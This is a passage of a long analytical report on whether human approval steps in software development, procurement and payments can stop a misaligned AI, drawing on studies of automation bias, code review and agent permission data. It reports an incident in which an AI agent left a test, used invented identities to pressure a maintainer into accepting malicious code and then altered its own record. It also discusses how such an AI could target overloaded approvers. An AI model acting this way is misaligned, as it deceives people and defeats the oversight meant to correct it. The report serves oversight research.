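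Dissanayake and colleagues saw a similar pattern in code review. Programmers who had just dealt with an obvious failure by the agent caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the next task. When one correct piece of work came in between, they caught only one of 11. Eleven tasks by six people is weak evidence, but the decline is in the same direction as the mammography result and discouragingly fast.

Rarity makes it particularly hard for an approver to stop a misaligned AI. The approver might see thousands of legitimate requests before the first bad one, which may come years into the job. Wolfe's volunteers knew what they were looking for, but the approver may not.

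### Deferring to the machine

An approver also tends to believe the system that prepared the request. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in pilots, and it has become a concern in medicine as AI tools spread.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested it with 27 radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the design. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms alongside a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. This is how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

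| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers lost nearly half their accuracy. The suggestions didn't come from a real AI, so the experiment measured only how people respond to advice they think comes from one. We probably can't use it to estimate how many errors occur in practice, because users would soon stop trusting a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

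*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a later study that tracked radiologists' eye movements. The radiologists typically found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI had wrongly failed to flag them. In those cases they also looked at fewer points and for less time. So they seem to have searched less carefully, rather than seeing the evidence and then deferring to the AI.

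When an AI agent asks for approval, it is also suggesting that the approver say yes. The agent often writes the summary of the request too, so a misaligned agent could choose what the approver notices. Asking the agent to explain itself may not help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also says that people defer more when a suggestion is harder to check, which is likely true of the requests that matter most.

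### Do two checkers catch more than one?

The usual response to an unreliable checker is to add another. Douglass and colleagues (2018) tested this in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* by planting mistakes in a simulation where nurses had to give drugs. Nurses working with a second checker noticed the wrong vial every time, while those checking alone noticed it 54% of the time. For a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, the figures were 33% and 9%. The second check helped, but the estimates are imprecise because the study had only 43 pairs of nurses.

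Double-checking seems to help less in ordinary hospital work. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses on children's wards. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses nearly always called a colleague over, but the colleague checked independently in only 36 cases (1%). In more than 90% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by announcing the dose before the colleague had worked it out. The required checks had no detectable effect on errors.

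When nurses did a second check that policy did not require, the odds of an error were 29% lower. This could be because nurses who volunteer for a check really want the answer, or because careful nurses both check more and make fewer mistakes. An observational study can't distinguish between these explanations.

Adding a second person does little to reduce automation bias. *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the automated system had failed to report, and as likely to follow the system's instructions when the other instruments contradicted them.

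The best-known failure of this kind in banking happened on 11 August 2020, when Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It also sent them about $894 million of its own money, repaying in full a loan that was not due for another three years. Citibank required three people to approve the payment. According to the district court's opinion, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021), a contractor in India entered it, a second contractor checked it, and a Citibank manager in the United States gave the final approval.

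The bank's software treated the interest payment as part of a repayment of the whole loan. Staff had to change three settings to keep the principal inside the bank, but they changed only one, which all three people believed was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank, but the warning gave no amount, and they expected some money to leave.

This was a shared failure, in which several checks fail together because they have the same flaw. In terms of the formula, Citibank's three approvals gave about as much protection as one. Each approver considered the point, so none was careless in the obvious sense, but all three made the same mistake. A fourth with the same training would probably have made it too. Someone who knew nothing about the software but asked how much money the bank was about to send might have stopped the payment.

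Citibank staff noticed the mistake the next day and had to ask for the money back. According to the law firm Choate (2022), some lenders returned about $385 million, but others refused to return more than $500 million. A court sided with those lenders in February 2021, and an appeals court didn't overturn the decision until September 2022.

### Two maintainers under pressure

The approvers in these studies mostly faced mistakes or planted errors. An open-source maintainer, who decides which changes go into freely available software, may face someone who is deliberately trying to get a bad change approved. Two cases show how much the outcomes can differ.

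The first case concerns xz, a compression program that most versions of the Linux operating system include. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it for years. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes in late 2021. During 2022, several other accounts complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to let someone else help run the project. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby and that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. He gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, including the power to publish new versions.

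In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version with a hidden back door. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it the next month because logins on a machine he was testing took about half a second longer than they should have. Most Linux users had not yet received the new version. Many researchers suspect the complaining accounts belonged to the same attackers, though nobody has established who was behind them.

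Jia Tan's important request to Collin was for a share of the power to approve changes. Jia Tan had done good work for free and seemed to be solving a real problem, so it is hard to say that Collin should have refused. Once he agreed, there was no separation of duties, and Jia Tan could both write and release a malicious change without his approval.

In the second case, the maintainer refused to accept malicious code from an AI agent. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well agents could solve hacking challenges. The agents had open internet access, and the developers' safety filters were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says one agent, running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, left the exercise and tried to insert the code into a real open-source project. The agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept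 the change. According to Scientific American, AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

The maintainer faced pressure similar to that on Collin, but in more favourable circumstances. AISI dates all of the behaviour to four days, while Jia Tan had more than two years to earn trust. The agent asked for approval of a specific piece of code, which a suspicious person could examine, and one member of the public did open it in a secure environment to see what it did. Open-source volunteers had also had two years to learn from the xz attack.

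AISI doesn't regard the outcome as reassuring. It writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". It also isn't certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. One refusal can't show how often human approvers stop bad requests, and if other agents have succeeded at something similar, it may not have been discovered yet.

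The refusal also didn't end the attempt. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The run stopped because AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving AISI's systems. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes a milder version of this behavior as normal, since agents are designed to look for another path when a user denies permission.

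### When does an approver do the job well?

Approvers seem to do best when they have few requests to consider, enough time and context to judge them, something at stake, and the freedom to refuse. The evidence for these conditions is uneven.

Reducing the number of requests helps, but perhaps less than the idea of approval fatigue implies. Anthropic's testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Yan also tested two designs that cut prompts from 18 to about 10 or 11. In one, an AI reviewer handled some actions itself, and in the other, participants wrote standing rules in advance. Neither did better than asking about every action. Participants with standing rules blocked less, mainly because they set most of the rules to "ask me" and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. But Yan's sessions lasted only a few minutes,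 so there was little fatigue to relieve.

Whether a request looks like a decision may matter more. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans it proposes. They may disagree with plans more often, but a plan also gives them something to have an opinion about. Organisations can also make bad requests less rare by planting harmless fakes, and can tell approvers at once whether they caught them. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans for this purpose.

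The evidence on time is mostly correlational. Programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of the difference must be time spent fixing the defect, but the successful programmers also spent a larger share of their time not typing, which suggests that they were reading or thinking. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds per action, which may be enough to reject a lounge pass but not to check a contract.

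Knowing the context seems to matter a great deal. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. Context also helped the Sri Lankan bankers who thought the transfer from Bangladesh Bank looked too large. Me-too approvals by distant managers are therefore less useful than the managers' seniority suggests, since a manager often knows less about the request than the person who made it.

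A personal stake may make approvers more careful, but the evidence is mixed. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors of automation bias when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Citibank's staff presumably cared about their jobs, but that didn't help them. A stake gives people a reason to look harder, but it can't supply knowledge they lack. It can also encourage approvers to let bad requests through if they expect more trouble for delaying a colleague's project than for approving something that goes wrong a year later.

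None of the experiments here directly tested the freedom to refuse, so the best evidence comes from the cases. The maintainer in the AISI incident owed the agent's invented identities nothing and could turn them down without consequence. Collin, by contrast, was tired, and the people complaining had made refusal look selfish. An employee whose manager is waiting for a payment may be closer to Collin's position, even if the rules allow anyone to stop a transaction.

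If these conditions could raise the catch rate from 5% to 60%, a plan that needs five independent approvals would get through 1% of the time instead of 77%. Those rates are roughly what Anthropic's most fatigued testers and Yan's participants achieved, but the two groups were judging different kinds of request, so an organisation should not expect to gain that much by redesigning its approvals. A misaligned AI that could choose its approver would also avoid the attentive ones and send its requests to someone with 200 others to review that morning.

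## How far has automation removed human approval from writing and releasing software?

AI agents do more of their work in software development than in any other field, and coding tools and code-hosting sites keep records of who approved what. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a fault in an online shop's checkout page. If the company used every approval step that is common in the industry, people would have to agree at five points:

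1. The developer accepts the agent's plan.
2. The developer allows individual commands, such as downloading a package or contacting a server.
3. A second engineer reviews the finished change, usually in the form of a pull request, which is a proposal to add a set of changes to the shared code.
4. Someone with the authority to do so merges the pull request, which makes it part of the shared code.
5. Someone agrees to release the new version to customers.

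Approvals of plans and commands arrived with agents, because developers who typed their own commands seldom needed permission. They are deliberate barriers against an agent's mistakes and against outsiders who try to hijack it. Approvals at review, merging and release are older. Companies introduced them to catch bugs and to make sure that more than one person understood the code, so they are incidental barriers to a misaligned AI. Many companies had automated release before agents arrived, letting software publish each merged change once it passed its tests. In those companies, review and merging are the last steps that a person has to approve.

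### Permission for each command

By the summer of 2026, many Claude Code users had turned off some or all of its permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed altogether. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without approval. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts they do see, but they reject 39% of plans.

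These rules give software permission in advance to act within set limits, but the limits were mostly nominal. About 5% of users allowed any command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything its user can. The share of users with a standing rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

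Users had themselves already removed much of the human approval step for commands before Anthropic changed the default. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have by default sent commands to an AI reviewer instead of the user. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default too. In October, it announced that the AI reviewer would become the default on the same three plans in most Claude apps.

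Whether a user lost a check depends on what they did before. Users who read every prompt lost their say over most commands, while those with a broad rule allowing Python commands gained a check, because the new mode ignores such rules and sends the commands to the AI reviewer. Users who had deliberately turned prompts off may have seen the least change, since Anthropic doesn't override a default that people chose themselves, although it may ask them once whether they want to switch.

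Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval after its AI reviewer refuses three times in a row, or 20 times in a session. The requests users see then should be rarer and more suspicious than the ones they used to see. If people miss bad requests partly because they are so uncommon, they may catch more of them when reviewing a short queue of doubtful requests.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which benefits when its agents run for longer. It also says that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted the new mode produce about 25% more pull requests, but these customers chose the mode and may have been more productive anyway. The figures on bypassed prompts seem more trustworthy because they are simple counts from the product's logs. They still help Anthropic's case, since an AI reviewer compares much better with no check than with a careful person.

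### OpenAI's version

OpenAI added an AI reviewer to Codex, its coding agent, in April 2026. Previously, users chose between approving actions frequently and not approving them at all. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that sessions with the AI reviewer stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval.

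One example covers 10,000 agent actions from use inside OpenAI. The agent carried out 9,280 of them in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files but can't do things like reach the internet. Those actions need no approval, whether the user or an AI reviewer is responsible for approvals. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The AI reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. In four of those seven cases the agent found a safer way to continue, which left the user with three questions instead of 720.

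Trębacz and colleagues found that the AI reviewer approved about 99% of the requests that users had already approved, so it rarely blocks what people allow. The rate doesn't measure whether it refuses the right requests, since a reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100%. OpenAI tested that on artificial cases.

OpenAI's staff had been avoiding approval prompts too. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One person had a standing rule that let the agent launch another copy of itself with the checks switched off. By the end of April, most use of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI, measured by text processed, went through the AI reviewer.

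According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, the feature has an AI reviewer approve requests in place of the user but leaves the agent's limits unchanged. A few requests still go to the user, such as permission to operate another application on the computer. The user can also overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of the same action. The AI reviewer assesses that retry too, taking the user's wishes into account, and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of refusal. In such cases, the user's approval is only part of the evidence for the decision. Human authority then lies mostly with whoever wrote the policy, often an administrator who will never see the request.

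### From approving to watching

Six months before it changed the default, Anthropic had already found that experienced users gave up approvals more often than new ones. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Some of this gap may exist because people who distrust an agent are less likely to use it 750 times.

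Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that users had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. It argues that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

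This is a reasonable account of how people supervise a tool they mostly trust. But watching is a much weaker barrier to a misaligned AI than approving, because the AI can act before anyone responds. The interruptions also seem to have had little to do with danger. The most common reason was to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a harmful action was not among the five most common reasons, though some of the corrections may have stopped one.

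The length of a turn also matters. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

### Review by a second engineer

Companies that stop approving an AI agent's commands often still expect a person to read the finished change. Anthropic names two such customers, Adobe and the self-driving vehicle company Nuro, whose agents work without approval prompts and hand engineers complete pull requests. A whole change gives a reviewer more context than 200 separate commands do. But this arrangement relies more on code review while the amount of code to review is growing quickly.

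*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what happens next. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The unnamed company gave the researchers its records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

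The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried its label for AI-written work. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
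|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests tripled. If the earlier shares held in early 2025, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, while the number that received a written comment rose by about two-thirds. Reviewers as a group therefore did more careful work than before, but that work grew more slowly than the number of pull requests.

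The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. An engineer may read a good change closely and have nothing to add, but this pattern looks more like reviewers running out of time than code no longer needing comments.

Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Overall waiting times then fell, but careful human review did not get faster. The slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented human review took at least 63 hours from first edit to merge before the surge, and at least about 73 hours in 2026. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around its human reviewers.

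None of this produced a visible drop in quality. Engineers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of bug fixes in the following two weeks. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden decline, but they warn that such measures miss problems that build up slowly. The measures are even less useful for detecting sabotage, because engineers undo a change when they notice a problem, and whoever put the back door in xz deliberately hid it.

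He and colleagues have less at stake in these results than Anthropic or OpenAI has in its own, but the company's records are private, so other researchers cannot check them. The results also come from a single company that was keen on AI and put no limit on its engineers' use of coding tools, so its reviewers were probably under more pressure than those at most firms.

### Is the same thing happening elsewhere?

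On GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, the share of public projects with signs of coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, according to Anthropic.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. Formal review mostly persisted. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, as in 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, so it seems to come from a small number of prolific contributors.

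The exception was 42 accounts that used automation to submit at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. People reviewed about half of such accounts' work in 2024, but less than 30% by 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the share fell only to about 40%.

By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had also fallen, to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use and to 46% for the rest. Bodkin and colleagues read this as a sign of reduced attention, but part of the decline may reflect longer code. The typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code, and if AI tools write more lines for the same job, the same number of comments will be spread over more lines. Bodkin and colleagues also had a reason to look for a decline, because they propose to remedy it with audits that test whether engineers understand their own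 work.

Reviewers also commented less on human-written code, so they seem to have too much to read overall, rather than to be approving changes with less scrutiny just because an AI wrote them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests were as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, and they drew about 9% more human comments. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) similarly found that pull requests from four of five agents attracted more comments on average than those from people, although they were merged sooner.

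Other research on GitHub is much less encouraging. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. According to a figure cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review. Changes that people write with AI help may not be reviewed much more often. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most of them closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of a project had their AI-assisted changes approved with less scrutiny than core members did, although a cautious project would give them more.

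The difference may partly reflect the kind of project. Duma and colleagues used a collection of pull requests from 2025, when many people were still trying agents out, and some of that work was probably done in personal projects with no second person to ask for a review. Bodkin and colleagues looked at organisations, many of which presumably already had rules about review. The kind of project can't be the whole explanation, because pull requests written by people in the same projects were more likely to be reviewed only by people than those written by agents.

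Human code review is still common in established projects, but reviewers give less attention to each line. The number of changes that no person reads can also grow, even where the review rate holds steady.

### Inside the AI companies

A misaligned AI would gain more from changing an AI company's code than a shop's, because the AI company's code trains and monitors the next models. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and also collected remarks by people at these companies about how they check it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published a scale of AI adoption in July 2026 and placed Anthropic on its third step. On that step, the safeguards are automatic reviews and controls on what agents receive, and people get involved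 only in exceptional cases.

Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work. Anthropic's definition of "leads" still requires a person to supervise the work and approve the result. Bodkin and colleagues object that someone can approve a result without understanding it.

These remarks show how some staff see their work, but they don't measure how many changes a person reads. Bodkin and colleagues say that no leading developer publishes figures on how well its people understand what agents produce. This may be partly because companies have more reason to measure automation. They can use a high share of AI-written code to advertise their products, but a figure showing little human review would be embarrassing and more useful to competitors and regulators than to the company.

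### Putting approvals back at Amazon

Companies can also restore approvals, and the best-documented attempt is at Amazon. Its cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an outage in December 2025. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times reported that the outage happened after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. Amazon called it a user error. The Stack reports that Amazon said an engineer had broader permissions than expected and the outage affected only one service. Amazon nevertheless introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the systems that customers use. It did not say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by AI agents.

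A second set of outages, on Amazon's shopping site in early 2026, led to a dispute about what the company changed. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, cites a Financial Times report that a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, planned to require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI at all. In that incident, there was already a person between the AI and the system, an engineer who believed and followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

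According to documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV summarises, Amazon also began a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 of its most important retail systems. Engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before it went live. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* says the aim was to add "controlled friction". If these reports are right, Amazon deliberately restored some of the delay that automation removes.

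Neither side's account is fully reliable. Amazon sells AI coding tools, so it has a reason to play down their part in an outage. The newspapers relied on leaked documents, and CNBC reported that someone deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes from one document before the meeting it was written for. The requirement for senior sign-off therefore remains disputed, but Amazon itself announced the peer review at AWS.

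Senior engineers would be sensible approvers, because advanced programmers caught hidden defects far more often than beginners in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. But they are scarce, and sending them every AI-assisted change could overload them in the way He and colleagues describe. Amazon's experience also suggests that companies restore approvals after failures that customers notice, so a misaligned AI that kept the site running would give them no reason to do so.

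### How far agents have spread beyond software

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions taken by agents, from agents that its customers had built on its models. Nearly half were for software engineering. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and online retail each made up no more than a few per cent. Counting tool calls overstates software's share of agents in use, because a coding agent may make hundreds of small edits to finish one job.

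A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Calls that looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, made up 0.8% of the sample, or about 8,000 calls. People were involved less often in the most complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest (87%), probably in part because approving each step of a long job is impractical.

Involvement is a much looser standard than approval, since it can mean that a person gave an instruction earlier. Anthropic used Claude to classify the data and found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper limits. But Anthropic cannot see approval steps that its customers apply after the model has finished. For example, a payment that an agent prepares may still need a manager's approval in the customer's accounting system.

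Software may also be a poor guide to how quickly other fields will give up approvals. Engineers can run code to see whether it works, but Anthropic points out that checking an agent's work in law, medicine and finance may take considerable effort, which could make people slower to trust it. The same difficulty could also make the remaining approvals harder to do well.

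## How much can software now pay and buy without a person's approval?

Companies divided up the work of buying long before software could do any of it, mostly because an employee who buys alone can invent a supplier and keep the money. Suppose a company wants 40 laptops for a new team. In a large firm, six people may have to agree before the supplier is paid:

| Stage | Who agrees | What that person might notice |
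|---|---|---|
| Request | The team's manager | The team has only 25 people |
| Choice of supplier | A buyer, often with legal and security staff | The supplier has no trading history |
| Order | Someone with authority to spend that much | The budget has run out |
| Delivery | Whoever receives the goods | Only 30 laptops arrived |
| Invoice | An accounts clerk | The bill doesn't match the order |
| Payment | A finance manager | The total or the payee looks wrong |

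A clerk compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record, which accountants call a three-way match. Under separation of duties, whoever adds a supplier to the company's list usually can't release payments to it. Companies set up these checks to prevent fraud and waste, but they also happen to be barriers to a misaligned AI that wants to buy equipment or computing capacity for its own purposes.

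Smaller companies have fewer of these checks. Ramp, which sells software for managing company spending, claims that 98% of US businesses have no purchasing department. In many of these businesses, one busy finance manager does most of the jobs in the table, so an agent that takes over may replace very little checking.

### Agents at each stage

Software now does much of the work at most of these stages. Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies that sell the software, so it is a better guide to what the products are designed to do than to how well they do it.

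Ramp (2026) announced agents for the first two stages in April. An employee describes what they need in plain English, and an agent asks follow-up questions, fills in the form and catches breaches of company policy before the request reaches an approver. Other agents carry out compliance checks for legal, security and finance staff, which Ramp says saves about two hours of research per request. In a version open to some customers, an agent also finds possible suppliers, collects their offers, scores them and recommends one.

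Coupa, which also sells purchasing software, has similar tools. It aims to cut the time between a request and the choice of a supplier by about 80% when software handles the whole process, though it says people will still oversee and approve the result (Coupa, 2026).

Microsoft offers an agent that watches a mailbox for suppliers' invoices. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the agent reads each PDF, looks for the supplier by tax number or by name and address, suggests which account to charge, and drafts an entry for the company's books. A person must approve the draft before it takes effect. A person must also approve any new supplier the agent wants to add, which helps prevent payments to fake suppliers. Microsoft says it tested the agent on hundreds of invoice scenarios, including malicious ones, but the FAQ gives no results.

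For the last stage, Coupa says an agent "autonomously ran" 14 batches containing 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in five weeks. The trade publication CFOtech interprets these as one customer's payments, but Coupa's wording is unclear. Coupa also reports that one company spent about $27 on AI credits and saved $2,000 worth of accounts staff's time in a week. In its announcement, Coupa doesn't say how many errors the agent made.

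According to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, the agent now prepares payment batches, but a person or a separate system must approve the release before the money moves. Previously, a person checked each invoice, confirmed that it matched what the company had approved, and grouped the payments by hand. The last human approval step in the table remains only if a person, rather than another system, approves the release.

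### What the last approver no longer knows

Coupa's 14 batches averaged about 171 payments and $1.4 million. At two minutes per payment, a finance manager would need almost six hours to check one batch, so the manager probably looks only at the total, the largest items and anything the software has flagged. Managers may have done the same when clerks prepared the batches, but then a clerk had handled every invoice. A manager with a doubt could ask the clerk, who might remember that the supplier had changed its bank details the week before. Now the manager would have to ask the agent or investigate from scratch.

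The manager who gives final approval still adds a delay, can refuse, and puts a name on the record. But the manager now has less context, because much of it came from people at the earlier stages, and those people no longer add their own judgment. An organisation chart wouldn't show the change, since the same manager still signs in the same place.

The manager's job also gets harder as the agent makes fewer mistakes. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* says users should ideally make few or no corrections before they finalise drafts. But people who rarely find a mistake are more likely to miss the next one, as the mammography experiments found. Microsoft still tells users to review every draft and warns them that the agent can't understand business context as people do.

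In the earlier arithmetic, a bad request had a 48% chance of getting past five approvers. If software replaces the first four and misses the request, that chance rises to 86%. But software may catch more bad requests than the approvers it replaces. If it caught 89% of them, as Anthropic's AI reviewer did with dangerous commands, about one in ten would get past both the software and the last approver. That one-in-ten estimate is only an illustration, because the 89% rate is for commands rather than invoices.

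Which case applies depends on where the bad request comes from. Software that compares every invoice with every order will probably catch more duplicate bills and crude forgeries than a tired clerk. It offers much less protection if the purchasing agent itself is misaligned, or if copies of one model write the request, vet the supplier and match the invoice. This would be a shared failure like the one at Citibank.

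Permissions can cause the same problem. Coupa now lets customers connect outside AI agents to its system, and each agent inherits the permissions of the employee who uses it. Coupa presents this as a security measure, and it does stop an agent from doing more than its user can. But if the clerk who enters an invoice and the manager who approves it both work through the same model, the records would show two people with different permissions even though one model had influenced both decisions. Microsoft gives its invoice agent a separate identity, so an auditor can at least tell which entries the agent made.

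### Expenses that no person approves

Software can now approve employees' expenses as well as process them. Ramp sells an agent that checks each claim against the company's policy and can approve those that clearly comply. If a vice-president pays for a seat upgrade within the limits, for example, nobody has to look at the claim. Ramp says reviewers can then concentrate on the 10–15% of transactions that need judgment, which implies that software alone would handle the other 85–90%.

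Each company decides which claims the agent may approve, but Ramp's *Set Up Policy Agent* says automatic approval may already be switched on for new customers who use the standard workflow. Customers with their own workflows have to add the agent themselves, and until then it only makes recommendations. Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals* says they can put it before, between or after the human approvers. A company could therefore use it as an additional check without removing any human approvers.

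According to Ramp's *Policy Agent Overview*, the agent passes claims to a person when it can't tell whether they comply. Companies can also give it notes that employees don't see. One customer used these to record that only certain teams may claim for mobile phones, and says the agent worked out who was on the sales team. Companies can therefore write down some of the context that only an approver used to know. These notes cover only the exceptions someone has thought of, while an approver can also notice things nobody anticipated.

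Human approval of expenses is among the least valuable barriers to an AI takeover. The sums are small, the money usually goes to known employees, and the purchase has often already happened. Losing this step would matter more if companies began using the same method for orders and supplier payments. The executives interviewed for PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval* expect something like this, with software handling routine approvals and people handling exceptions and unusually large exposures. All four work for companies that sell payment or finance technology.

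### Paying with a fingerprint

A consumer purchase usually has only one approver, the shopper. In the UK and the EU, payment companies must apply strong customer authentication when someone starts an electronic payment. This generally means checking two of three things: something the person knows (such as a PIN), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). A shopper who buys a coat online may get a message from their bank showing the shop and the amount, and the payment doesn't go through until they unlock their phone and approve it.

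Strong authentication is meant to stop card thieves, but it also incidentally hinders AI agents. The law firm Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) notes that an agent can't enter a PIN or supply a fingerprint in the usual way. One solution is to give the agent a token, a piece of data that stands in for the card or login and shows that the user has already authenticated. The token can expire quickly and work only for certain purchases. Current rules don't explicitly cover authentication that no human starts, so Freshfields suggests that firms may need guidance from regulators.

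An agent can add a check to a consumer purchase or remove one. Normally the same shopper fills the basket and approves the payment, so there is no separation of duties. If an agent fills the basket and the shopper confirms it, one party prepares the purchase and another checks it. If the agent also makes the payment, no person is involved at that step.

On 2 March, Santander (2026) announced Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent. The payment used Mastercard's system for agents and the bank's real payment network, but in a controlled environment and within preset limits. Santander described it as a pilot, not a commercial launch. Electronic Payments International lists earlier Mastercard transactions in Australia in January and New Zealand in February. These transactions show that banks' systems can carry payments by agents, but they are little evidence of how many people will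 let an agent pay for them.

### Permission given in advance

Delegated authority is permission given in advance for software to act within set limits. The simplest version is a spending cap. Freshfields also describes prepaid "AI wallets", from which an agent can spend without asking until the money runs out, and single-purpose tokens that replace card details and let the consumer set limits.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules that shops, payment companies and agents can adopt, has a more precise method. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls each signed permission a mandate. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, while a closed mandate covers a specific basket at a specific price. AP2 also uses the more descriptive names Intent Mandate and Cart Mandate.

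Suppose someone asks an agent to buy running shoes for under $120 while they are at work. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out what happens:

1. The agent drafts open mandates containing the limits.
2. A screen that no AI model controls shows them to the user, who authenticates and signs.
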